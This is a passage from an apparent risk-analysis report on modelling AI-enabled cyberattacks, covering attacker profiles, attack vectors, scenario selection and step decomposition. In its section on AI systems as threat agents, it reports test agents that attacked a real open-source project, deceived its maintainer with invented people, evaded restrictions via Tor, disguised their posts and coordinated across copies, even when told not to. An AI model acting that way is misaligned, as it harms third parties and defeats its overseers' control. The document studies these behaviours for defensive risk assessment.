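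RAND's experts also scored, from 1 to 5, how feasible each method of stealing a model was at each level. Each score is for a single operation against an average technology company with basic security. It already accounts for whether the attacker would be willing to attempt the operation, so multiplying it by an estimate of intent counts willingness twice.

The NCSC assessment of January 2024 sorts attackers into only three groups, but it rates how much AI would help each at different stages of an attack over the following two years. The numbers below show only the order of its ratings: 0 is no uplift, 1 minimal, 2 moderate, 3 plain "uplift" and 4 significant.

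| | Highly capable states | Capable states, companies that sell to states, organised crime | Less-skilled hackers for hire, opportunistic criminals, hacktivists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | High | High | Opportunistic |
| Reconnaissance | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Deceiving staff and obtaining passwords | 3 | 3 | 4, starting low |
| Malware and exploits | Possible, size not given | 1 | 2, starting low |
| Lateral movement | 1 | 1 | 0 |
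| Exfiltration | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Lateral movement means spreading from one machine to others inside the network, and exfiltration means getting stolen data out. The original wording is easy to misread because the key ranks plain "uplift" above "moderate uplift". Unlike the other entries, the one for the most capable states' malware and exploits, "realistic possibility of uplift", gives the chance of an increase but not its size. A novice who gains a lot from a low base can still be far less dangerous than a state that gained almost nothing.

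RAND's scale is better for specifying the attacker, because another analyst can check the staffing and budget. The NCSC table is more useful for deciding which steps need a separate estimate of uplift. It also has a row for intent, which RAND's definitions lack. Neither gives the number of attackers or how often they attack.

The hospital gangs belong in the middle column of the NCSC's table, which rates lateral movement as "minimal uplift". But the assumed state for 2026 includes AI agents that work through an unfamiliar network for hours. The table's two-year period ended in January 2026, so the analyst should keep its layout and fill in new ratings.

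### Evidence from banned accounts

AI companies can observe some attackers directly. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They selected accounts with enough detail to analyse, summarised what each user had done, and matched the actions to ATT&CK, MITRE's public list of attackers' techniques. This produced 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques.

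Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the attacker's profile, how much the AI model contributed, and the actual or potential impact. They added these components instead of multiplying them, so that someone with clear malicious intent and working malware still gets a high score when no victim is known. Adding is sensible for deciding whom to investigate, but it would be a mistake in a likelihood estimate, where the probability should be zero if the attacker has no intent or no capability. They say that the scores don't predict whether an attack will succeed.

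The high-risk users differed mainly in what they asked the model to do. Most users wanted help with preparation, and 560 of the 832 used Claude to develop malware. Only 54 used it for lateral movement, and their average score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Extracting stored passwords and controlling other machines remotely were also several times more common among users with the highest scores. The scoring may explain some of this pattern, because it gives such activities a lot of weight.

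The number of techniques a user tried was a poor guide to danger. The median was 16, and the correlation with the risk score was only 0.27. The one group described as scoring 100 was behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. It used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk users. It stood out because it had connected Claude to standard hacking tools and let Claude run large parts of the operation, including deciding what to do next. ATT&CK has no entry for that, so someone who asks for help with 30 techniques over a year gets the same count as someone whose AI agent chains 30 together inside a government network.

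Users' technical skill was no better a guide, with a correlation of 0.28 with the score after Guru and colleagues removed skill from it. An agent's profile should therefore state whether the agent uses AI for advice, to write code or to run the attack. The hospital gangs use AI to run the attack until they reach the backups, where a person has to step in.

These data cover only those users of one company whom it caught and could describe in detail. They exclude attackers who use downloaded models, a competitor's model or no model at all. One person may also have several accounts. The share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues attribute the rise partly to more live attacks, but allow that better detection may have contributed. Even if the change is real, a share of banned accounts can't show how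 many attackers exist, how often they attack or how often they succeed, so the analyst still has to get those numbers elsewhere.

### How a profile changes by 2030

RAND defines OC3 by comparison with ten experienced professionals but doesn't specify what AI tools they have. This will matter a great deal by 2030, and an analyst can settle it in one of two ways.

OC3 can be defined in two ways as AI improves. One is to fix the level at what ten professionals could do with the tools of 2024. More threat agents then reach the level over time, and one person with good AI agents might run an OC3 operation. The other is to fix the resources, so that OC3 always means about ten professionals with up to $1 million and the best tools they can get. The number of threat agents at that level then stays roughly the same, while each can do more.

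Either approach works, but mixing them inflates the threat. Suppose ten gangs are at OC3 in 2026. By 2030, better tools make each gang twice as likely to succeed, and 20 individuals can each do what a gang could do in 2026. If everyone attacks equally often and defences stay the same, the total threat is equivalent to 10 × 2 + 20 × 1 = 40 gangs of 2026. An analyst who counts 30 agents at OC3 and gives all of them the gangs' new success rate gets 30 × 2 = 60.

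Better AI changes some attributes of threat agents less than others. In the assumed state for 2030, AI agents carry out the whole intrusion, but people still choose the victims and negotiate. A gang with two negotiators can't handle a hundred ransoms at once, however many networks its software can enter. Better AI also doesn't directly make anyone more willing to endanger patients, although easier attacks and quicker payments may tempt people who would not have bothered before. The analyst should adjust the number of threat agents, their attempts and their success rates separately, with a reason for each, to avoid counting one improvement in AI three times.

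### AI systems as threat agents

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) set AI agents a hacking challenge on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. The testers had deliberately left internet access open and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those ten runs to its own model, Mythos 5, which made 43 runs in all. In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

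An AI system can be described by its propensity, meaning how often it takes harmful, unsanctioned steps in a given kind of situation. This is the useful substitute for a criminal's intent, which has no close equivalent here. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and it attacked the project because it was looking for a way to finish its task.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) measured this in 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and Anthropic's later Opus 5.5 in none. When Mythos 5 didn't attack, its reasoning usually cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account, whereas Opus 5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. A system held back only by obstacles will probably attack more often as it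 becomes more capable.

Asking a system what it would do does not reliably measure its propensity. In replays of the original incident, Järviniemi and colleagues added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. When asked directly, Mythos 5 then usually answered that an attack would harm a real person, but it still attacked in every run. After the researchers added an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

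The measured rates are also hard to apply outside the tests. Newer Anthropic models attacked less but suspected much more often that the exercise was a test of their alignment, so their better behaviour may not carry over to ordinary use. GPT-6 Astra has the opposite problem, since in 89% of runs it stated that the results it saw were fabricated, and it might have acted differently had it thought they were real. AISI says it can't yet estimate how likely such behaviour is in other settings, so it would be wrong to multiply the 21% rate (nine of 43 runs) by the number of AI agents that hospitals use.

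Skill and time can describe AI systems as well as human attackers. Testers can give an AI system the same hacking tasks as a person and record how long it keeps trying. Access also applies to AI systems and deserves more attention, because the system's operator grants most of it. An AI agent inside a hospital's network resembles RAND's insider, with few resources of its own and a lot of access. RAND's dollar limits are of little use for describing such an agent, because its budget is mainly computing time that someone else pays for.

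When the threat agent is an AI model, the number of agents is the number of running copies. Criminal gangs decide more or less separately, but copies of one model share the same training, so a dangerous tendency in one is likely to be in all of them. Copies can also help each other. In the AISI test, one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. A hundred copies may therefore produce no incidents for months and then many in one week, a pattern that an average annual rate would hide.

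### Attackers who respond to defences

A profile with a fixed number of attempts does not fully account for how attackers respond to defences. In 2006, the US Department of Homeland Security estimated the risk of bioterrorism with an event tree in which experts assigned probabilities to terrorists' choices, such as which pathogen to use. A committee of the US National Academies argued in its 2008 review, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, that terrorists choose in response to what defenders do, so the analysis should instead model their choices as decisions by an intelligent adversary.

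Suppose a gang can attack hospital company A, where it has a 10% chance of success, or company B, where it has a 4% chance. Past cases suggest that gangs choose A 70% of the time, so the overall chance of success is

0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 4% = 8.2%.

Company A then moves its backups offline, which cuts the gang's chance of success there to 2%. If the gang keeps choosing its targets as before, its overall chance of success is now 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 4% = 2.6%. But a gang that notices the change will attack company B every time and succeed 4% of the time. The security improvement still helped, but by less than the 2.6% figure suggests, and it left company B worse off.

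Brown and Cox, in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011), add that attackers may know things the defender doesn't. Even a well-calibrated expert can then give a misleading probability. Suppose intruders can reach the backups at five of ten hospital companies, but the analyst doesn't know which five. A 50% chance of reaching the backups is a fair estimate for a company picked at random, but gangs that scout first will attack only the vulnerable five, where this step almost always succeeds. Cheap AI reconnaissance makes this more of a problem, because more gangs can scout before choosing their targets.

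One reply is that Kaplan and Garrick use probability to express a degree of belief, and people can have such beliefs about choices as well as machines. An analyst may reasonably think there is a 70% chance that a gang will attack company A, but it would be a mistake to keep that figure after company A has changed its defences. This reply answers the National Academies' objection if the analyst re-estimates the attacker's choice for each set of defences. It is less effective against Brown and Cox, because the analyst still lacks the attacker's information and can allow for scouting only by raising the estimate.

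Another reply is that the alternatives also need uncertain inputs. Modelling attackers as decision-makers requires estimating what they want, what they know and how well they choose. A model that assumes they always find the best option will overstate the threat from a careless gang. Many attackers, including those who send the same malware to random addresses, hardly adapt, so past attack rates describe them fairly well over a year or two.

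The amount of adaptation to allow for therefore depends on the agent. Fixed rates are reasonable for most OC1 and OC2 attacks. For OC3 and above, the analyst should re-estimate the attacker's choice of target and route whenever defences change, and also calculate the result if every attacker picks the weakest target. The analyst should do the same for AI agents, even when no human attacker is behind them. The agent in the AISI test used the Tor anonymity network to get around restrictions on GitHub, and edited its earlier posts to look harmless when someone publicly challenged its code.

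The estimate of 40 attempts a year in the hospital case is based on the defences of 2026, when many companies keep backups where an intruder can reach them. If most of those companies moved their backups offline, some gangs would turn to those that hadn't, and others might stop encrypting files and threaten to publish patients' records instead. The second group would still be extorting hospitals, but no longer trying to cause the 24-hour closure in the scenario.

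## Listing attack vectors and choosing which scenarios to model

If the hospital company blocks phishing, the gangs can look for a flaw in its website or go through one of its suppliers. An analyst therefore lists the possible attack vectors, combines them with attackers and targets, and chooses which combinations to estimate in full. Any combination overlooked at this stage will be missing from the final likelihood.

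### The main vectors

| Role of AI | Vector | What the attacker does | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Deception | Uses AI to write messages or imitate people, so that someone hands over access or money | A fake email from the IT department asks a nurse to log in |
| Tool | Finding and exploiting flaws | Uses AI to search software for weaknesses and turn them into a way in | A weakness in the appointments website opens the internal network |
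| Tool | Malware | Uses AI to write or adapt programs that spy, steal or lock files | A program locks the admissions database |
| Target | Prompt injection | Hides instructions in text that an AI system will read | An email gets the booking assistant to cancel appointments |
| Target | Poisoned data | Alters the data that a model learns from or consults | A triage model learns to rank some urgent cases too low |
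| Target | Supply chain | Tampers with a model, program or service that the victim gets from someone else | The company installs a transcription model with a hidden backdoor |
| Target | Theft of model weights | Copies the trained parameters of a model | A thief takes them from the developer that supplies the hospital |

Deception, flaws and malware long predate AI agents, so analysts can estimate a baseline from past attacks. They have far fewer past attacks on AI systems to work from.

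Theft of model weights is unusual because the attacker can use the stolen target as a tool. RAND points out that the thief avoids the cost of training, a reported $78 million for GPT-4, and can then use the model without restrictions or monitoring. A theft from an AI developer could therefore change the assumed state in the hospital scenario by giving criminals a model they could not otherwise get.

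An AI system that attacks without anyone asking it to can use the same vectors. The agent in the AISI test combined a supply chain attack on an open-source project with deception of its maintainer.

### RAND's grid for one target

Each combination of agent, target and vector is a candidate scenario. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* scores such combinations for a single target, the weights of an AI model. It covers 38 vectors in nine categories at all five operational capacity levels, for a total of 190 scores.

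The RAND team collected attack vectors from the literature and from interviews with 32 experts, including government security specialists and staff of leading AI companies. It kept a vector if it found evidence of a real attack, if several experts vouched for attacks that were not public, or if most experts who commented thought the vector was new but likely. The experts gave estimates, commented on draft scores and then discussed them at workshops. Most commented on fewer than half of the vectors. The final scores are a rough consensus rather than a calculated average.

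A score of 1 means a chance of success of up to 20%, 2 means 20–40%, 3 means 40–60%, 4 means 60–80% and 5 means more than 80%. One vector from each category appears below, followed by counts for all 38:

| Category (number of vectors) | Example | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code (4) | Finding and exploiting a flaw unknown to the software's maker | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
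| Compromising credentials (4) | Deceiving staff | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Undermining access controls (4) | Exploiting flaws in their code | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Bypassing the main security system (3) | Finding a less secure copy of the data | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| AI-specific (5) | Getting a model to run code through a prompt | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks (3) | Eavesdropping and wiretaps | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
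| Physical access (7) | Planting a portable device | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Supply chain (3) | Compromising code that the company builds into its own | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Human intelligence (5) | Bribery | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| **Vectors scored 4 or 5** | | 0 | 2 | 13 | 18 | 29 |
| **Vectors scored 1** | | 28 | 23 | 9 | 1 | 0 |

The number of vectors with at least a 60% chance of success grows most, in relative terms, between OC2 and OC3, from two to 13. The two at OC2 are deceiving staff and attacking software that the victim hasn't updated. OC5, the top of the scale, adds another 11, seven of which involve people, buildings or suppliers, so a list limited to hacking would miss much of what distinguishes the most capable states.

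The OC3 scores are harder to interpret than the rest. RAND says each score represents the category member best able to carry out that attack, so the column may combine a syndicate's skill at finding flaws with a disgruntled employee's access to the building, a combination no single attacker has. A note to the scores describes them differently, as the chance for an arbitrary member of the category. For the hospital gangs, the analyst can use the scores to decide which vectors to consider, but shouldn't copy them as probabilities.

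A score of 1 alone does not justify dropping a vector, either. If 20 amateurs try independently and each has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Success here means only that the attack brings the thief closer to the weights, so a complete theft would be less likely.

The experts mostly agreed about digital attacks and about the less capable attackers. They disagreed much more about physical access, supply chains, human intelligence and what states can do. Most agreed that nobody knew the answer for the AI-specific vectors. RAND marked seven vectors as liable to change very rapidly: the five AI-specific ones, plus deceiving staff and cracking passwords. It didn't mark the discovery of unknown flaws, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) includes vulnerability discovery among the abilities that have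 advanced rapidly in language models. Anyone using the grid for 2026 should probably rescore that vector first.

The right list also depends on the target. RAND left out poisoned training data and any prompt injection that doesn't lead to running code, because neither is likely to help someone steal weights. Both would be among the first vectors to consider for the hospital's booking assistant. When Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapted the grid to the theft of algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind AI models, they listed 44 vectors. Six were new, including the risk from former employees and getting researchers to reveal an idea in conversation. Another was a form of data poisoning, which became relevant because the target had changed.

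### From 560 combinations to nine scenarios

Murray and colleagues at SaferAI also varied the target. They combined the five operational capacity levels, a government list of critical infrastructure sectors and seven types of cyberattack, which gave 560 combinations. Modelling all of them in detail was impractical, so the team looked for a small set that would represent the most important risks.

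In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, the team applied the method by first merging the sectors into four groups with similar weaknesses, attackers and consequences. Hospitals, banks and IT companies went into a group of "financially attractive and data-rich" targets. Some of the seven attack types were only one step of an attack. Phishing, for example, does no damage until the attacker uses what it yields. The team therefore worked with cybersecurity experts to define whole attacks instead, such as ransomware and the sabotage of industrial equipment.

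The researchers then combined attackers with targets, added the attacks, and cut down the result according to several rules:

- **History.** They favoured attacks that had been common in the past, such as ransomware against companies.
- **Plausibility.** They removed unrealistic combinations, such as amateurs attacking critical infrastructure.
- **Expected uplift.** They kept a scenario only if they expected AI to noticeably increase the chance of success, the number of attacks or the range of possible targets.
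- **Duplication.** They removed scenarios that were very similar to others.

Murray and colleagues add novelty as a consideration, meaning attacks that were impossible before AI. Four cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds helped to refine the list over several rounds. Nine scenarios remained:

| Attacker | Scenario |
|---|---|
| OC1 | Email fraud against businesses |
| OC2 | Data theft and extortion with purchased logins |
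| OC2 | Phishing and password-stealing malware, by criminals who sell access to networks |
| OC3 | Flooding a service with traffic until it stops working |
| OC3 | Ransomware against a small company |
| OC3 | Ransomware against a large company |
| OC4 | Sabotage of a small infrastructure facility |
| OC4 | Sabotage of a large infrastructure facility |
| OC5 | Espionage with malware that changes its form |

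Including two ransomware scenarios and two sabotage scenarios makes sense even on a short list, because the victims in each pair differ in size. This lets the researchers examine whether AI helps the same attackers take on larger and better-defended targets.

The nine scenarios omit transport and emergency services, although these formed one of the four target groups. They include AI only as the attacker's tool, and omit cases where it is the target or the attacker. The team also measured all harm in dollars, which makes the scenarios comparable but would hide the most important part of the hospital case. Large-company ransomware is the closest match for the hospital gangs, but the attackers in that scenario enter through a flaw in a public-facing application, not a phished login. They also want to lock and steal data, and the model would change little if the victim were an emergency department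 instead of a bank.

The team chose scenarios in which it expected uplift, so the average uplift across them is weak evidence about cyberattacks in general. Adding up the harm from all nine scenarios also would not give the total risk from AI-assisted attacks, because most of the original combinations have no estimate.

### Why people overlook missing scenarios

SaferAI explicitly prefers historically common attacks, which is reasonable because they leave records from which to estimate a baseline. But this preference makes attacks that only become practical with AI less likely to be selected. Murray and colleagues say they included a few novel aspects for diversity, but novelty is not among the four selection rules in the companion paper, and all nine scenarios are recognisable types of attack.

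Jackson and colleagues explain why this is a bigger problem for AI than for reactors or aircraft. Traditional risk assessment assumes that analysts can identify most kinds of failure in advance, but general-purpose AI systems work in open-ended settings and can fail, or help attackers, in ways that are hard to list beforehand.

People are also bad at noticing what a list leaves out. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment that the three researchers had published in 1978. They gave college students a fault tree of reasons why a car might fail to start. The students estimated how many of every 100 delays of at least a minute came from each branch. The full tree had six named branches, such as battery and fuel problems, and a seventh for "all other problems". Students who saw the full tree attributed 7.8 of every 100 delays to the seventh branch.

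Another group saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and mischief. The first group had attributed 39 of every 100 delays to those three causes, so the second group should have attributed about 46.8 to "all other problems". Its figure was only double the first group's, and the students assigned far too many delays to the three branches they could still see.

A follow-up study found the same effect, and people who saw a shortened tree also thought a car was less likely overall to fail to start. Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience on average were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students.

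Later research was slightly more encouraging about expertise. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, but still didn't adjust fully for the missing branches. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested three explanations: that people fail to think of the missing causes, that they are unsure which branch a cause belongs to, and that they trust the tree too much. Failing to think of the causes was a general problem, and uncertainty about the branches made it worse.

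These experiments tested everyday faults rather than attacks, but there is little reason to expect threat analysts to do better. Mechanics regularly see cars that won't start, whereas an analyst may never have seen the attack that is missing from the list. If the effect carries over, leaving out a vector will make the listed ones look too important and the total risk look too small.

### Allowing for what the list misses

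An "everything else" entry, like Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category, at least gives scenarios missing from the list a place in the estimate. The hospital case needs one because its outcome covers closures from any extortion attack, but its attack chain and all 40 expected attempts begin with phishing.

The 1978 experiment suggests that experts asked to guess the size of this entry will usually guess too low. Past cases are a better starting point. In an invented example, 20 of 25 similar closures in other countries began with a phished login and five began in other ways. The analyst would then add one closure for other routes to every four that the phishing model predicts. If cheap AI tools for finding flaws raised the share of other routes from one in five to two in five, the analyst would add two closures for every three. The past record can't show which share will apply in 2030, so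 it makes sense to calculate both.

Murray and colleagues concede that modelling specific pathways will "inevitably miss some real-world possibilities" that an expert might consider when judging the overall outcome. As another check, an analyst can ask experts for the chance that a gang gets into the network by any route and compare the answer with the estimates for the listed routes. It is best to ask before the experts see the list, since a shortened list can lower their estimate of the total.

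Outsiders can suggest scenarios that the original team would not. After drafting their grid, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked workshop participants and attendees of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which vectors were missing or redundant. For the hospital, it would be useful to ask an admissions clerk and someone who runs an emergency department, either of whom may know of a dependency that isn't in any network diagram.

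But outsiders from the same profession may overlook the same attacks. RAND found that even some senior security experts didn't know about certain methods or assumed they were infeasible. National security experts also told RAND that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew about had never become public, so consulting people outside government wouldn't reliably uncover them. RAND assumes there are more vectors that security experts don't know about, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that their longer list is not exhaustive either.

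Working back from the harm can reveal routes that a list of familiar attacks leaves out. Jackson and colleagues describe a method by Wisakanto and colleagues that traces paths forward from an AI system's capabilities and backward from the harm to its possible causes. The method is more systematic because it goes through categories of capability, knowledge and access instead of starting with well-known attacks. But Murray and colleagues object that it can produce an overwhelming number of scenarios, so the analyst still has to choose which ones to model. It also depends on someone recognising each cause.

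For the hospital, the analyst would ask what else could stop emergency admissions for 24 hours. The laboratory that processes urgent blood tests might be offline while the admissions software still works, or criminals might have attacked the supplier that rents the hospital its software. A single attack on that supplier could close hospitals belonging to several companies at once. But the outcome as written requires an attack on a company that runs hospitals, so the supplier attack wouldn't count towards it and shouldn't go under "everything else". The analyst can widen the outcome and start the estimate again or, more simply, keep the hospital scenario as it is and write a separate one for the supplier.

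## Breaking an attack into steps

An analyst who breaks an attack into steps can ask different experts to estimate the steps they know best. If the question is how likely a gang is to close a hospital for 24 hours, a security specialist can estimate some of the steps and a hospital manager the rest. A single expert asked about the whole attack would have to weigh phishing, network monitoring, backups and the hospital's paper procedures all at once, and probably knows only one or two of these well.

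### Kill chains, ATT&CK and ATLAS

The best-known list of attack steps is the kill chain from the defence company Lockheed Martin. It has seven stages: reconnaissance (studying the target), weaponization (preparing the malicious file or program), delivery (getting it to the victim), exploitation (making it run), installation (securing a lasting foothold), command and control (directing the compromised machines from outside) and actions on objectives (doing what the attacker came to do). *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) uses the kill chain to work out where AI would help attackers most.

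The first six of the kill chain's seven stages cover getting into a system and keeping access to it. Almost everything that determines whether a hospital closes happens in the seventh, so for this scenario the kill chain gives too little detail at the end and rather a lot at the beginning.

MITRE's ATT&CK is much more detailed. It groups attackers' behaviour into tactics, which are goals such as initial access, and techniques, which are ways of achieving them, such as an email with a malicious attachment. The October edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026) gives 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for company networks. There were 14 tactics until April, when MITRE split "defense evasion" into stealth and the impairment of defences, according to that month's edition of *Updates* (2026). Counts from different years can therefore differ because analysts used different versions.

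ATLAS has the same structure as ATT&CK but covers attacks on AI systems, and MITRE links ATLAS tactics to their ATT&CK counterparts. Reconnaissance in ATLAS, for example, includes finding out which AI models the victim uses. MITRE's entry *AI Agent* describes attackers who take over an AI agent already on the victim's system and use it to pass on their commands. A description of an attack through the hospital's booking assistant would therefore need steps from both catalogues, ATLAS for the takeover and ATT&CK for what the intruder does next. MITRE (2026) has also begun to write playbooks for defenders to rehearse such attacks, starting with prompt injection against organisations' chatbots.

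The two catalogues are most useful for checking whether a chain of attack steps has left something out. Neither gives the order of the steps or how likely each technique is to work.

### Attack trees

A chain follows one route. An attack tree also shows the alternatives, using the "and" and "or" gates of a fault tree with the attacker's goal at the top. Here is one for the hospital, with only the first branch worked out:

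- Emergency admissions stop for 24 hours ("and": the gang needs all four)
  - Initial access ("or": any one is enough)
    - A phished staff login
    - A flaw in a public website
    - A supplier's connection to the network
  - Spread inside the network
  - Deployment without being stopped
  - Disruption lasting 24 hours

An attacker has to pay for everything under an "and" but only for the cheapest option under an "or". Suppose a phished login costs a gang $5,000, a website flaw $20,000 and a supplier's connection $30,000. If the hospital company blocks phishing completely, the gang can switch to the website flaw for an extra $15,000, which it can afford if it has $100,000 per attempt. An analyst who had mapped only the phishing chain would conclude that the company had stopped the attack.

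An attack tree doesn't order the steps under an "and", but their order matters for estimating likelihood, as it does in an event tree. It makes sense to draw the tree first, to look for other routes, and then write out one path through it as a chain.

### The hospital attack in four steps

| Step | The step succeeds when | Main barriers |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The gang can use an account or machine on the company's network | Staff who report the message; extra login checks |
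| Spread inside the network | The gang can reach the admissions systems of at least one hospital | Separation between networks; monitoring |
| Deployment without being stopped | The gang has locked those systems, and any backups within reach, before anyone intervenes | Staff who isolate machines once the locking starts |
| Disruption lasting 24 hours | The hospital takes no emergency patients for 24 hours in a row | Offline backups; paper procedures |

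Each step is a state the gang has to reach, not a method of reaching it. "Sends a convincing email" would be a poor first step, because the gang might send one and fail to get in, or get in without one. States also go out of date more slowly than methods, so the same four steps can be used for both 2026 and 2030.

The last step depends more on the hospital than on the gang. A hospital with a well-rehearsed paper procedure might keep admitting patients even with every screen locked. Security staff may know little about these procedures, so the analyst should ask people who run emergency departments.

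### How fine the steps should be

Four steps may look crude beside 479 sub-techniques. Murray and colleagues generally split the chance of success quite finely, since that is the most complicated part of their models. They start from the harmful event, work backward to what it requires, and follow several rules about when to stop:

- Keep splitting until an expert can estimate each step and the model includes every distinct way in which AI could help. If AI helps the gang both to choose which employee to deceive and to write the message, the estimate for initial access has to cover both.
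- Avoid steps whose outcome sends the attack down a different path. A step called "obtains an ordinary or an administrator's login" would need two different chains after it.
- Leave out anything the attack can succeed without. Stealing patients' records puts pressure on the company to pay, but it doesn't close the emergency department.
- Don't count the same failure twice. If monitoring catches the gang while it is spreading, the attack is already over, so the estimate for deployment should cover only the defences that act later.
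- Don't split a step if choosing the parts would introduce more error than it removes. This usually happens when there are data on how often a step succeeds but not on how. If a register records how many phished logins end in locked systems, that figure is probably better than separate guesses about everything in between.

Small steps are easier to estimate because they are more self-contained. They are also easier to connect to tests of AI systems, because most benchmarks measure a narrow skill. For example, a test of how well an agent moves through a practice network is evidence about the step in which the attack spreads, but no benchmark measures whether an agent could force a hospital to close. Small steps also show which defence would reduce the risk most.

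Any way of splitting an attack into steps risks leaving out routes, and experts may imagine different attacks when they estimate the steps. One might estimate the spread step while picturing a gang that moves quietly for six weeks, and another might estimate deployment while picturing a gang that does everything in one weekend. Each estimate could be reasonable, but together they would describe an attack that no gang would carry out. Giving all the experts the same written account of the attack, including the gang's pace, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

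Using more steps also makes more work for the experts. Murray and colleagues aim for about five levels of AI capability per step and ask each expert for four numbers at each level: a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and a confidence that the truth lies between them. Each expert therefore gives about 80 numbers for a four-step chain and 240 for a twelve-step one, and may revise them all after a discussion. For the hospital, four steps are a sensible start. Initial access is the first one to split if better data turn up, because AI affects it in several ways.

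### Finding the bottleneck by cost

The 2025 framework from Google DeepMind is the most detailed published effort to find bottlenecks. Rodriguez and colleagues began with more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google had recorded from groups in over 20 countries. The published examples include looking up known software flaws and brainstorming a public relations campaign, so the data show what attackers wanted from AI, not how often they succeeded. For that reason, "attempts" is more accurate than "incidents", the term others have used.

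Rodriguez and colleagues used these and other records of attacks to choose seven representative types, including phishing, malware and denial of service. They favoured types that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI. SaferAI's 560 combinations used the same seven types.

The researchers then asked ten of Google's offensive security experts what it would cost to repeat 13 major attacks from 2010 onwards, including the 2021 ransomware attack on Ireland's health service. The experts assumed the work would be done by a median Google security specialist without AI. Each expert estimated the days of work and direct expenses for every stage of two attacks, then reviewed a colleague's figures. The researchers converted the days to dollars at a salary of $500,000 and called a stage a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the attack's total cost.

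| Kill chain stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.2% |
| Weaponization | 9 | 35.9% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.3% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.8% |
| Installation | 2 | 3.2% |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.4% |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 17.6% |

Preparation is the largest cost, which fits the common worry that AI will help people who can't write malware themselves. But these figures are averages over a few very different attacks. Without SolarWinds, a 2020 espionage campaign, the average cost of the final stage drops from $525,000 to $16,500. A criminal who earns much less than $500,000 would also divide spending differently between labour and equipment.

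The 10% threshold is low for a chain of seven stages. If an attack's costs were spread evenly, each stage would account for about 14% of the total and count as a bottleneck. The result also depends on how finely the analyst divides the attack. If weaponization were split into four equal parts, each would account for about 9%, and the largest bottleneck in the table would disappear.

Rodriguez and colleagues propose measuring AI's effect by how much it reduces the resources an attacker needs at each bottleneck. The evidence includes how long the AI takes, how often it succeeds, how much skill its user needs and how easily it repeats the task against other targets. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an early-2025 model, solved 11 of the 50 unpublished hacking challenges they gave it. Its success rate was 40% on tasks about avoiding detection and about 6% on exploiting flaws. They concluded that AI was mainly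 making attackers faster and more numerous, rather than giving them breakthrough abilities.

These scores are now far out of date. By June 2026, Guru and colleagues described a Claude model that could find and exploit flaws at close to the level of the most skilled human researchers. The method has lasted better, but the main published test results are success rates. Turning them into money saved also requires judging how much of a real attacker's work the challenges represent.

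### Cost, probability and capacity

Murray and colleagues put more weight on the likelihood of each step than on its cost. They think likelihood can be just as useful for identifying bottlenecks and may apply to more kinds of risk. For example, a budget in dollars is a poor way to describe an AI system acting on its own.

The bottleneck can differ depending on whether steps are measured by cost or by probability of success. In a hypothetical attack, each attempt requires malware that costs $95,000 to prepare and always works, and an employee must be tricked into letting it in, which costs $5,000 and works one time in ten. The malware is the bottleneck by cost, but tricking the employee is the bottleneck by probability. A gang with $1 million can make ten attempts and expect one success. If AI halves the cost of the malware, the gang can afford 19 attempts and expect about two successes. If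 AI instead doubles the chance of tricking the employee, the gang can also expect two. An analyst who looked at only one measure would miss one of these improvements.

Reuse makes the difference larger. If the same malware works against every target, the gang pays for it once and can afford 181 attempts, with about 18 expected successes. A survey in which experts estimate the cost of each attack separately, as the Google experts did, can therefore make a one-off expense look like a lasting obstacle.

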